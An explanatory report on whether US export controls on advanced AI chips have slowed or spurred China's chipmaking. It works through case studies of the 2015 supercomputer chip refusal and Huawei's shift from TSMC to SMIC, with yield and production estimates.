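# Do Export Controls on Advanced Chips Speed Up the AI Arms Race? China's Semiconductor Development, Taiwan, and Countries Without Chips of Their Own

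## How AI chips are made, what the export controls forbid, and what is in dispute

An export control is a rule that forbids companies from selling listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and decides on the licences. Defenders of the policy say it keeps China's computing power well below what it would otherwise be. Critics say it has pushed China to build its own industry faster. They include the head of Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the field. Some critics also say the policy has intensified the rivalry between the two countries.

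Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can copy and send. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders can detect large collections of chips, measure their computing power and keep them from a buyer, and that a few companies dominate several steps of their manufacture. Developers also need more chips every year. The computing power used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

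### From design to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that carries out many calculations at once. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading ones, such as the H100. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys sell the software for designing chips. Nvidia has a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, make its chips. The dominant foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's leading foundry is SMIC.

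The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres; a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Nvidia's Rubin design uses a TSMC process that fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, according to 2026 figures from the research group Epoch AI.

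Much of that difference comes from lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest lines in one pass, and the Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the machines. A foundry without them has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print a single fine layer in several passes, a method called multipatterning that takes longer and ruins more dies. American and Japanese companies make many of the other tools a foundry needs, such as those for etching and depositing thin films.

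The yield is the share of dies that work. It falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 51% of dies measuring 665 mm² would work, compared with 67% of dies measuring 400 mm². Those are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 successor, the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to get more working chips from SMIC.

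A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies with thousands of short connections to the processor. Huawei's foreign HBM has come mainly from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. China's own producer, CXMT, is about two generations behind. Packaging then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a silicon base with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip holds two large logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package. TSMC leads in packaging too.

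Finished chips go into servers, which are installed by the thousand in data centres. American companies own most of the largest data centres. Five big technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Supplies of memory and packaging have not kept up with that demand, so even buyers who don't need an export licence have to wait.

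AI chips differ so much in computing power that the number made is a poor measure of output. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's processing performance by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number made. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. This measure uses performance on paper and leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's.

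### What the rules forbid

Some controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive listed goods only under licence, though a company can sometimes avoid this restriction through an unlisted subsidiary or partner. Other controls require a licence to sell chips above a set level of performance to any customer in China. BIS measures processing by "total processing performance", the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of refusal.

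The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or tools. Controls covering only goods shipped from the United States would not reach far, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that the rule works because all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

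The United States made the aim of the 2022 rules public before it published them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech given in Washington that September, Sullivan (2022) said the country had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

The main measures are below. The main source for those up to 2025 is the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The sources for 2026 are notes from two law firms, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

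| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Huawei joins the Entity List; the foreign direct product rule then bars foundries using US technology from making its chips without a licence |
| October 2022 | China needs a licence for AI chips at the level of Nvidia's A100 or above, and for tools to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China |
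| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools; 140 organisations join the Entity List |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing of AI chips; the next administration declines to enforce it |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, its next adapted chip |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 |
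| November 2026 | Chips need a licence if they are bound for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of remote computing power |

The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. In August 2025 BIS approved the H20 for sale after all, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, and the January 2026 rule loosened the controls further. Any claim about their effects therefore needs to specify which controls and which months it covers.

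### The two claims

The argument that export controls slow China starts from its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools. Good AI chips need a leading foundry, and a leading foundry needs tools that China cannot buy, so SMIC remains at the 7-nanometre generation or slightly beyond while TSMC advances. Huawei therefore makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful, so the gap in total computing power is wider than the gap in either quantity or performance alone. McGuire considers China equal or superior to the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the only area where the United States can hold a lead. Even under assumptions about Huawei's production that McGuire called very aggressive, its output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

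McGuire's high case assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that it produced 800,000. By that estimate, sceptics of Chinese production had been too low by half or more, but the conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is so much larger. Epoch AI still puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

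The argument's weakness is that it compares Huawei with Nvidia, when its claim requires comparing China with controls to China without them. Huawei already relied on Taiwan before the controls reached it. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, as ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, points out. So some of today's gap between the two companies would exist under any policy.

Critics have made the opposing case since the controls began. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in October 2022, set out their reasoning. They argued that Chinese designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and could not make better chips without customers to pay for the work. The controls would give them those customers. ITIF adds that the controls also hurt the American side, because Nvidia loses revenue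 in China that it could have spent on developing its next chip.

The best evidence on this side concerns chipmaking tools. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report that Chinese-made equipment held only 10–15% of China's market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support, and 35% by 2025. They attribute the rise to Chinese chipmakers' fear of losing foreign suppliers, which made them want domestic equipment in a way that Beijing's subsidies for supply never had.

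Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters much the same in May 2025. He said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" (Fortune, 2025), and he called the policy "a failure". He also put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 50%, down from nearly 95% about four years earlier, as DW reported. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, which is a reason to treat his view with caution. The drop in market share is also weaker evidence of Chinese progress than it looks, because Nvidia's share would fall if imports shrank, even if Chinese production did not grow.

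### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions: whether China's own chip output grew faster than it would have without the controls, whether China's total computing power from every source ended up higher or lower, and whether the rivalry itself sped up. Critics tend to conclude that the policy failed because output grew, while defenders tend to conclude that it worked because computing power is scarce, and both facts can be true.

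China's total computing power is the sum of what it makes, what it imports (legally or not) and what it rents abroad. Controls can raise domestic production and still lower the total. If every Huawei Ascend chip made in 2026 existed only because of the controls, which is more than any critic claims, the controls would add 880,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's figures. In McGuire's scenario for open sales of the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100, China imports three million of them in one year. On those numbers, the controls leave China about two million H100-equivalents worse off in a single year.

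The figure of three million is a contestable assumption. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Beijing has urged firms to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and plans a cap on imports. McGuire regarded China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a bargaining move. If China was not bargaining, the loss is smaller than the scenario implies. Imports still matter, though, because Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek rely mainly on Nvidia hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*.

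The answer may also depend on the date. A country could lose computing power for five years and then gain it, if the industry it built in the meantime came to supply more than the imports it gave up. Shivakumar and colleagues expect something like this and warn that America's advantage may be short-lived. Epoch AI, by contrast, projects that Huawei will still be unable to catch Nvidia in 2030. The disagreement is hardest to resolve for the 2030s, because neither side has data for that decade.

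Rivalry speeds up when governments spend more, bring deadlines forward, retaliate, or decide that caution is too great a disadvantage. A state that feels short of chips may do all of these even with less computing power than before. China has answered American controls with its own limits on exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. But Washington has also used its controls in bargaining. In July 2025 it dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing the magnets.

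Debate over the controls often describes AI development as a race. "Losing this race is not an option," Senator Tim Scott told a hearing on the controls on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang, who wants to sell more chips abroad, started from the same premise, writing that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). These statements do not show that the controls created the race, because Sullivan was already describing a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" three weeks before the October 2022 rule. The rivalry helped to produce the controls, so any effect of the controls on the rivalry must be additional to what already existed.

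### How to test a case

Assessing each episode requires knowing what Washington denied and when the denial took effect, what China was already doing, what followed, and what else could have caused it. Of these, accounts of Chinese progress most often leave out what China was already doing.

Domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips and tools with Chinese-made ones, was state policy in China eight years before the October 2022 rule. In 2014 the government adopted a national chip policy, backed by a state investment fund, that aimed for a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. Made in China 2025, a broader industrial plan from 2015, set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. Shivakumar and colleagues put the public funding at about $150 billion so far. Domestic producers reached roughly 30%, with help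 from foreign suppliers. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. A new Chinese factory or chip after 2022 therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it. A break in the earlier trend would be stronger evidence. The jump in the share of Chinese-made tools looks like such a break, although the gains probably came mostly in older kinds of chip, which the controls restrict least.

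Shivakumar and colleagues mention that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the October rule was in force for less than three months of that year, so it can hardly explain most of the fall. It would also be a mistake to treat the controls as fully effective from October 2022, because the initial thresholds let Nvidia go on selling China the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the chips they replaced, for another year. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, attributes much of the success of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to that gap in the controls. Allen supports the controls but holds that they "can at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

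Chips counted as Chinese production can also contain foreign-made dies. Huawei breached the controls by obtaining about three million dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these were enough for computing power equal to about a million H100s. Many Ascend chips from 2024 and 2025 probably contain these dies, so growth in the number of Ascend chips in those years partly reflects what TSMC made for Huawei by mistake.

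## The 2015 refusal of Intel chips to Chinese supercomputer centres

Critics of the controls on AI chips often cite the United States' decision in 2015 to stop Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. When a third Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in June 2026, *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, revived the argument, saying the sanctions had "become a catalyst for innovation". The decade after the refusal provides some evidence for that view, but TaihuLight is the weakest part of that evidence.

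### What Washington refused

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2 with Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. In June 2013 it topped the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers. The ranking uses Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. Tianhe-2 scored 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 quadrillion calculations a second, out of a theoretical peak of 54.9. TOP500 reported in 2015 that the machine was to be doubled that year to a peak of 110 petaflops with more of the same Intel chips. But Feldman (2017) writes in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that the upgrade was to use Knights Landing, the next generation of Xeon Phi.

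In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the department put NUDT and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List. The stated reason was that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015).

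The measure was narrow by later standards. It covered four organisations, and officials were to review licence applications case by case. It did not name the organisation building TaihuLight, and it left Chinese foundries free to buy foreign tools.

### TaihuLight was already on its way

TaihuLight scored 93 petaflops, 2.7 times as much as Tianhe-2. It had 40,960 SW26010 processors with 260 cores each, for a total of more than 10 million cores. If the refusal had caused the whole project, Chinese engineers would have had to design the processor, manufacture it and assemble the machine in less than two years, even counting from August 2014.

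Work on the Sunway chips began long before the 2015 refusal. The SW26010, the chip used in TaihuLight, was the fourth generation of its line, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016). The third generation, the 16-core SW1600, powered Sunway BlueLight in 2011, and the same research centre designed both machines. TaihuLight also had support from a national research programme under the five-year plan for 2011–15, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016). Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the embargo "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the machine was already due to get the new Sunway chips.

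The refusal probably did not decide which machine ranked first either. Tianhe-2 reached about 62% of its theoretical peak on the Linpack benchmark. At the same rate, an upgraded machine with a peak of 110 petaflops would have scored about 68 petaflops, well below TaihuLight's 93. So China would probably have led the June 2016 ranking with a domestic processor even without the refusal, which deprived it of a faster second machine.

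### What happened to the upgrade

Tianhe-2 is a better test of the claim because NUDT was the organisation that lost its supplier. NUDT replaced the Intel accelerators with its own, the Matrix-2000, and called the upgraded machine Tianhe-2A.

NUDT presented the new accelerator at a conference in Frankfurt months after the listing, which is too soon to have designed it from scratch. The Next Platform reported from the conference that NUDT had worked for years on digital signal processors, the kind of chip the Matrix-2000 derives from. According to the chip encyclopedia WikiChip, NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000 before the ban and accelerated its development afterwards. This is evidence for a modest version of the critics' claim, namely that the refusal sped up an existing project.

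The refusal also delayed Tianhe-2A. NUDT hoped to install the new accelerators by 2016, but HPCwire (2017) reported that the upgrade was only about a quarter complete in September 2017, putting it about two years behind the original plan. The design called for 35,584 Matrix-2000s and a peak of 94.97 petaflops, 14% slower than originally planned. Tianhe-2A kept its Intel Xeons as the main processors.

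Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, wrote in a report on the upgrade that the Matrix-2000 performed at about the same level as Knights Landing. But the Matrix-2000 had a lower peak speed, at 2.46 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), while Dongarra's own slides list up to 3.46 for Knights Landing. It was still about twice as fast as the Intel accelerators it replaced, and NUDT had it working in about two years.

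The refusal may have had its largest effect on what Chinese institutions were willing to buy. In *International HPC Activities*, a set of slides from September 2016, Dongarra summed up the attitude after the American action as "Anything but from the US". According to the slides, China's new five-year plan included an exascale machine (one exceeding 1,000 petaflops) with no US chips. But Beijing had adopted its national chip policy in 2014, before the listing, so the refusal at most strengthened an aim China already had.

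### Fast processors, slow memory

TaihuLight's Linpack score also overstated how well it could do many kinds of work. Linpack uses a dense matrix, one with few zeros. For a matrix with n rows, the computer does about (2/3)n³ operations on n² numbers, so it can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A machine with fast processors and slow memory can therefore score well.

Another test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), uses a sparse matrix, in which almost every entry is zero. Most rows have 27 other entries. In the main step, the processor uses each of these for one multiplication and one addition, and then has to wait for the next. Many scientific simulations work this way. Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek (2016), in *HPCG Update*, published the results for June 2016, and the top three were:

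| HPCG rank | Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 | 0.580 | 1.1% |
| 2 | K computer (Japan) | 10.5 | 0.554 | 4.9% |
| 3 | Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 93.0 | 0.371 | 0.3% |

TaihuLight was about a third slower than the machine it had just displaced. It was slower even than the K computer, which had a ninth of TaihuLight's Linpack score.

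The reason is the SW26010's memory bandwidth. The chip can carry out 3.06 trillion operations a second, but its memory supplies only 136.5 billion bytes a second. To run at full speed, it has to perform 22.4 operations on every byte it receives, compared with about seven for Knights Landing. A sparse calculation performs two operations on each eight-byte number, or a quarter of an operation per byte, which limits the chip to 34 billion operations a second, about 1% of its peak.

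Dongarra nevertheless judged that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". Three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for large-scale scientific computing, had run their programs on it. But getting programs to run well took a lot of work. Ten people adapted one atmosphere model, and its code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000.

### More listings and less information

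Washington later added more of China's supercomputer industry to the Entity List. In June 2019 it listed the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) described these two and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale work. In April 2021 the Bureau (2021) added seven more organisations, including the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight, the Shanghai designers of its processor, and the national centre in Shenzhen.

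By then China was building exascale machines and keeping them out of the ranking. *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) reports that OceanLight, a successor to TaihuLight, passed 1,000 petaflops in 2021, as did a prototype of Tianhe-3. Frontier, the first American machine to do so, went into production in May 2022. Morgan adds that the Chinese machines used older manufacturing processes, ran hot and were presumably expensive.

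A Chinese scientist involved in the work said that submissions to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Dongarra gave Ling, a reporter for the same newspaper, the more specific reason that having the world's fastest computer might provoke further American restrictions. Neither account is official, but both are consistent with China's own ranking of its 100 fastest computers, which also left out the exascale machines, as Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* noted.

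Foreign analysts had to piece together China's progress from leaks and scientific papers. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), for example, reports a calculation on 107,520 new Sunway processors with 41.9 million cores, and describes the machine's memory capacity as still "relatively modest". The controls thus made their own effect harder to measure. In 2016 China had about a third of the systems in the TOP500. In November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Much of that fall is probably due to missing submissions, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power China has.

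LineShine, in Shenzhen, ended the absence in June 2026 with a Linpack score of 2,198 petaflops. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it also came first on HPCG, with 22 petaflops. Its processors have high-bandwidth memory in the package, and its HPCG score is 0.8% of its peak, a higher share than TaihuLight's.

The backfire argument fits LineShine better than TaihuLight, because the denial came before work on LineShine's hardware began. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Washington listed the Shenzhen centre in 2021 and the hardware work started in 2023. Xinhua calls the system fully domestic. Morgan says Huawei helped design the processor, but the centre has not disclosed which foundry made it. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC the obvious candidate, though only by elimination.

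### How far the comparison reaches

These cases show that a government with a chip design programme already under way can replace a denied processor in a few important machines, though Tianhe-2A was delayed by about two years. They also suggest that a refusal makes state buyers less willing to depend on American suppliers again. Both findings probably apply to AI chips.

The comparison with the later controls is weaker for manufacturing. In 2015 Washington withheld finished chips from four customers. TaihuLight's processor used a 28-nanometre process, which was not the most advanced even in 2016, and nobody was trying to keep China from making chips at that level. The later controls restrict the tools for making advanced chips, and they cut Huawei off from its foreign foundry.

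Supercomputer rankings are also a poor guide to computing power for AI. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use shorter ones, which AI chips process much faster. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine came fourth, with less than half the score of the American machine El Capitan. Dongarra puts LineShine's theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers at about 11,000 petaflops. An H100 has a peak of nearly one petaflop at that precision, so the theoretical peak of the world's top-ranked supercomputer equals that of about 11,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce AI chips with 80 times that computing power in 2026.

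The largest difference is production volume. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors and LineShine 45,360. Nvidia makes that many AI chips in about three days, according to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. TaihuLight cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($280 million), including the building and software. A government that needs 41,000 processors once can pay for the dies that fail, but money helps less when a country needs millions of AI chips every year, because each failed die uses foundry capacity that could have gone to a working one.

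## Huawei and SMIC after the loss of Taiwanese manufacturing

In 2015 Washington withheld finished processors from a few Chinese supercomputer centres. In 2019 and 2020 it went further and cut Huawei off from TSMC, the foundry that made the chips Huawei designed. Huawei turned to SMIC, which had no EUV machines and little experience with advanced chips. Critics of the controls often cite what the two companies have made since as proof that the policy backfired.

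### How Huawei lost its foundry

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. American companies then needed a licence to supply it, but TSMC could keep making its chips in Taiwan because the listing alone covered few foreign-made goods. On 15 May 2020 the department restricted this production by amending the foreign direct product rule. Foreign manufacturers that used US technology or software now needed a licence to supply Huawei with items Huawei had "produced or developed", according to a legal note on JD Supra. Some chips already in production could ship until 14 September, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, to stop Huawei from buying substitutes.

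SMIC was the obvious replacement, although the 14 nm chips it had begun making in 2019 were about two generations behind TSMC's. In December 2020 the US government added SMIC to the Entity List as well. A Commerce Department official told reporters that to make chips at 10 nm and below, "they certainly would need a U.S. tool", and called the listing a "technology redline" (Export Compliance Daily (2020)).

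According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*, officials would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would review everything else case by case. Most of the machines that make a 7 nm chip with DUV light also make older chips, so they are not uniquely required for advanced ones and the presumption of denial did not cover them.

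### Seven nanometres without EUV

TSMC had already shown that a foundry could do without EUV at this level, since its own first 7 nm process, in 2018, used DUV light. The difficulty is how closely a DUV machine can print lines. In one pass it manages a spacing of about 80 nm, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The finest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a spacing of about 40 nm. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation and does not match any particular dimension on the chip.)

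Multipatterning closes the gap. A common form, self-aligned double patterning, works like this:

1. The foundry prints parallel ridges of a temporary material, 80 nm apart.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the tops and sides of the ridges and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the ridges.
4. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls stand 40 nm apart.
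5. It etches the layer below, using the walls as a stencil.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new ridges halves the spacing again. The process always produces unbroken parallel lines, so the foundry needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit, and each must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

The added steps take up machine time, and each one can ruin some dies. If a process had 30 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the dies, it would lose 26% of them, because 0.99 to the power of 30 is 0.74. Production also takes longer at SMIC, which needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Engineers therefore wait longer to find out whether a process change helped.

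In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor called the Kirin 9000S. The analysis firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a 7 nm-class process. TechInsights had already found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the October 2022 controls existed, although many commentators took the phone as a sign that those controls had failed. Huawei's previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, was a 5 nm chip made by TSMC, so the loss of TSMC had left Huawei using an older generation of manufacturing than it had three years earlier.

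Huawei's own spending is better evidence that the controls stimulated Chinese manufacturing. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from effectively none in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. A chip designer with access to TSMC has little reason to build factories, so the increase is hard to explain without the controls.

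### Taiwanese dies in Chinese chips

Huawei also regained access to TSMC's manufacturing for AI chips by using a proxy. According to Epoch AI, the proxy was Sophgo, and the roughly three million dies Huawei obtained came from about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. The dies can be used in both the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die, and the 910C, which has two. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

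Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. These chips needed a little over two million logic dies in total. Although SMIC made some of the dies, Huawei could in principle have built all of the chips with dies from TSMC, so the growth in Ascend shipments up to the end of 2025 is very weak evidence of what China could manufacture by itself.

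The Ascend 950, which went into volume production in early 2026, is a better test because it depends much more heavily on SMIC. SMIC makes the chip's dies with N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. Huawei sells two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for processing users' prompts. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating answers and for training models.

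### Why the newer chip has smaller dies

The 950's two logic dies are each 40% smaller than the 910C's. Chip designers usually want more silicon per chip, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei gave some up to improve yield.

The table shows how much a smaller die could help. It uses the simple yield formula, Y = e^(−DA), for both dies, with an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The calculation assumes a standard 300 mm wafer and ignores the partial dies at its edge.

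| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one logic die | 6.65 cm² | 4.0 cm² |
| Average defects per die | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Dies per wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Working dies per wafer | 28 | 79 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 14 | 40 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 11 | 20 |

The 950's die is smaller than the 910C's, so Huawei gets nearly three times as many chips from a wafer. Each 950 is weaker relative to an H100. A 910C does about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 79% of an H100's rate, while a 950 does 1,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, 51% of an H100's rate at that precision. A wafer of 950s still yields about 80% more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs.

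No defect rate for SMIC is public. In a separate example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the yields would be 18% and 35%, and the case for small dies would be even stronger. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's production called its yields "underwhelming", according to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story published by Gulf News.

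Unlike the 910C, the 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers natively, an advantage its score does not reflect. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2,000 trillion operations a second, about the speed of an H100 with 8-bit numbers. This may be why Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI puts it at half an H100.

### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 on the supply of memory, because memory currently limits how many chips Huawei can finish. It calculates how many chips each source of memory could support, then converts those chips into H100-equivalents.

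| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is just under 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The largest entry, 750,000 chips, is one of the least certain because it is a production target attributed to Huawei, not a count of chips made. The smuggling figures are guesses based on the revenue of two distributors, and Epoch AI describes them as speculative.

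Other forecasts have been far higher and far lower. Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every logic die that China could produce. They did not expect this to happen, and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign memory, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. Most of the difference between 300,000 and 1.5 million comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei then designed the 950PR for the stage of language-model work where slow memory does least harm. Even five million 910Cs would equal only about 17% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

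Huawei's own plans fell between the low forecast and Epoch AI's estimate. In September 2025 it was aiming for 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and 100,000 of a newer chip, according to Gulf News. If Epoch AI is right, it will make twice that.

The yield calculation supports the view that SMIC is no longer what holds Huawei back. At 40 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 27,000 wafers, or 2,200 a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively expect SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so the 950s would take up less than 4% of that. With four times as many defects, they would take up about 40%. That would still be possible, but expensive, because SMIC also makes phone processors on those lines. Huawei probably settled on the smaller dies when foundry capacity was scarcer.

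Demand exceeds supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, a 2026 Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a single data centre, half the total that Epoch AI estimates for the year.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). The claim is plausible, but Nvidia's sales there had nearly vanished by then, so it is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes.

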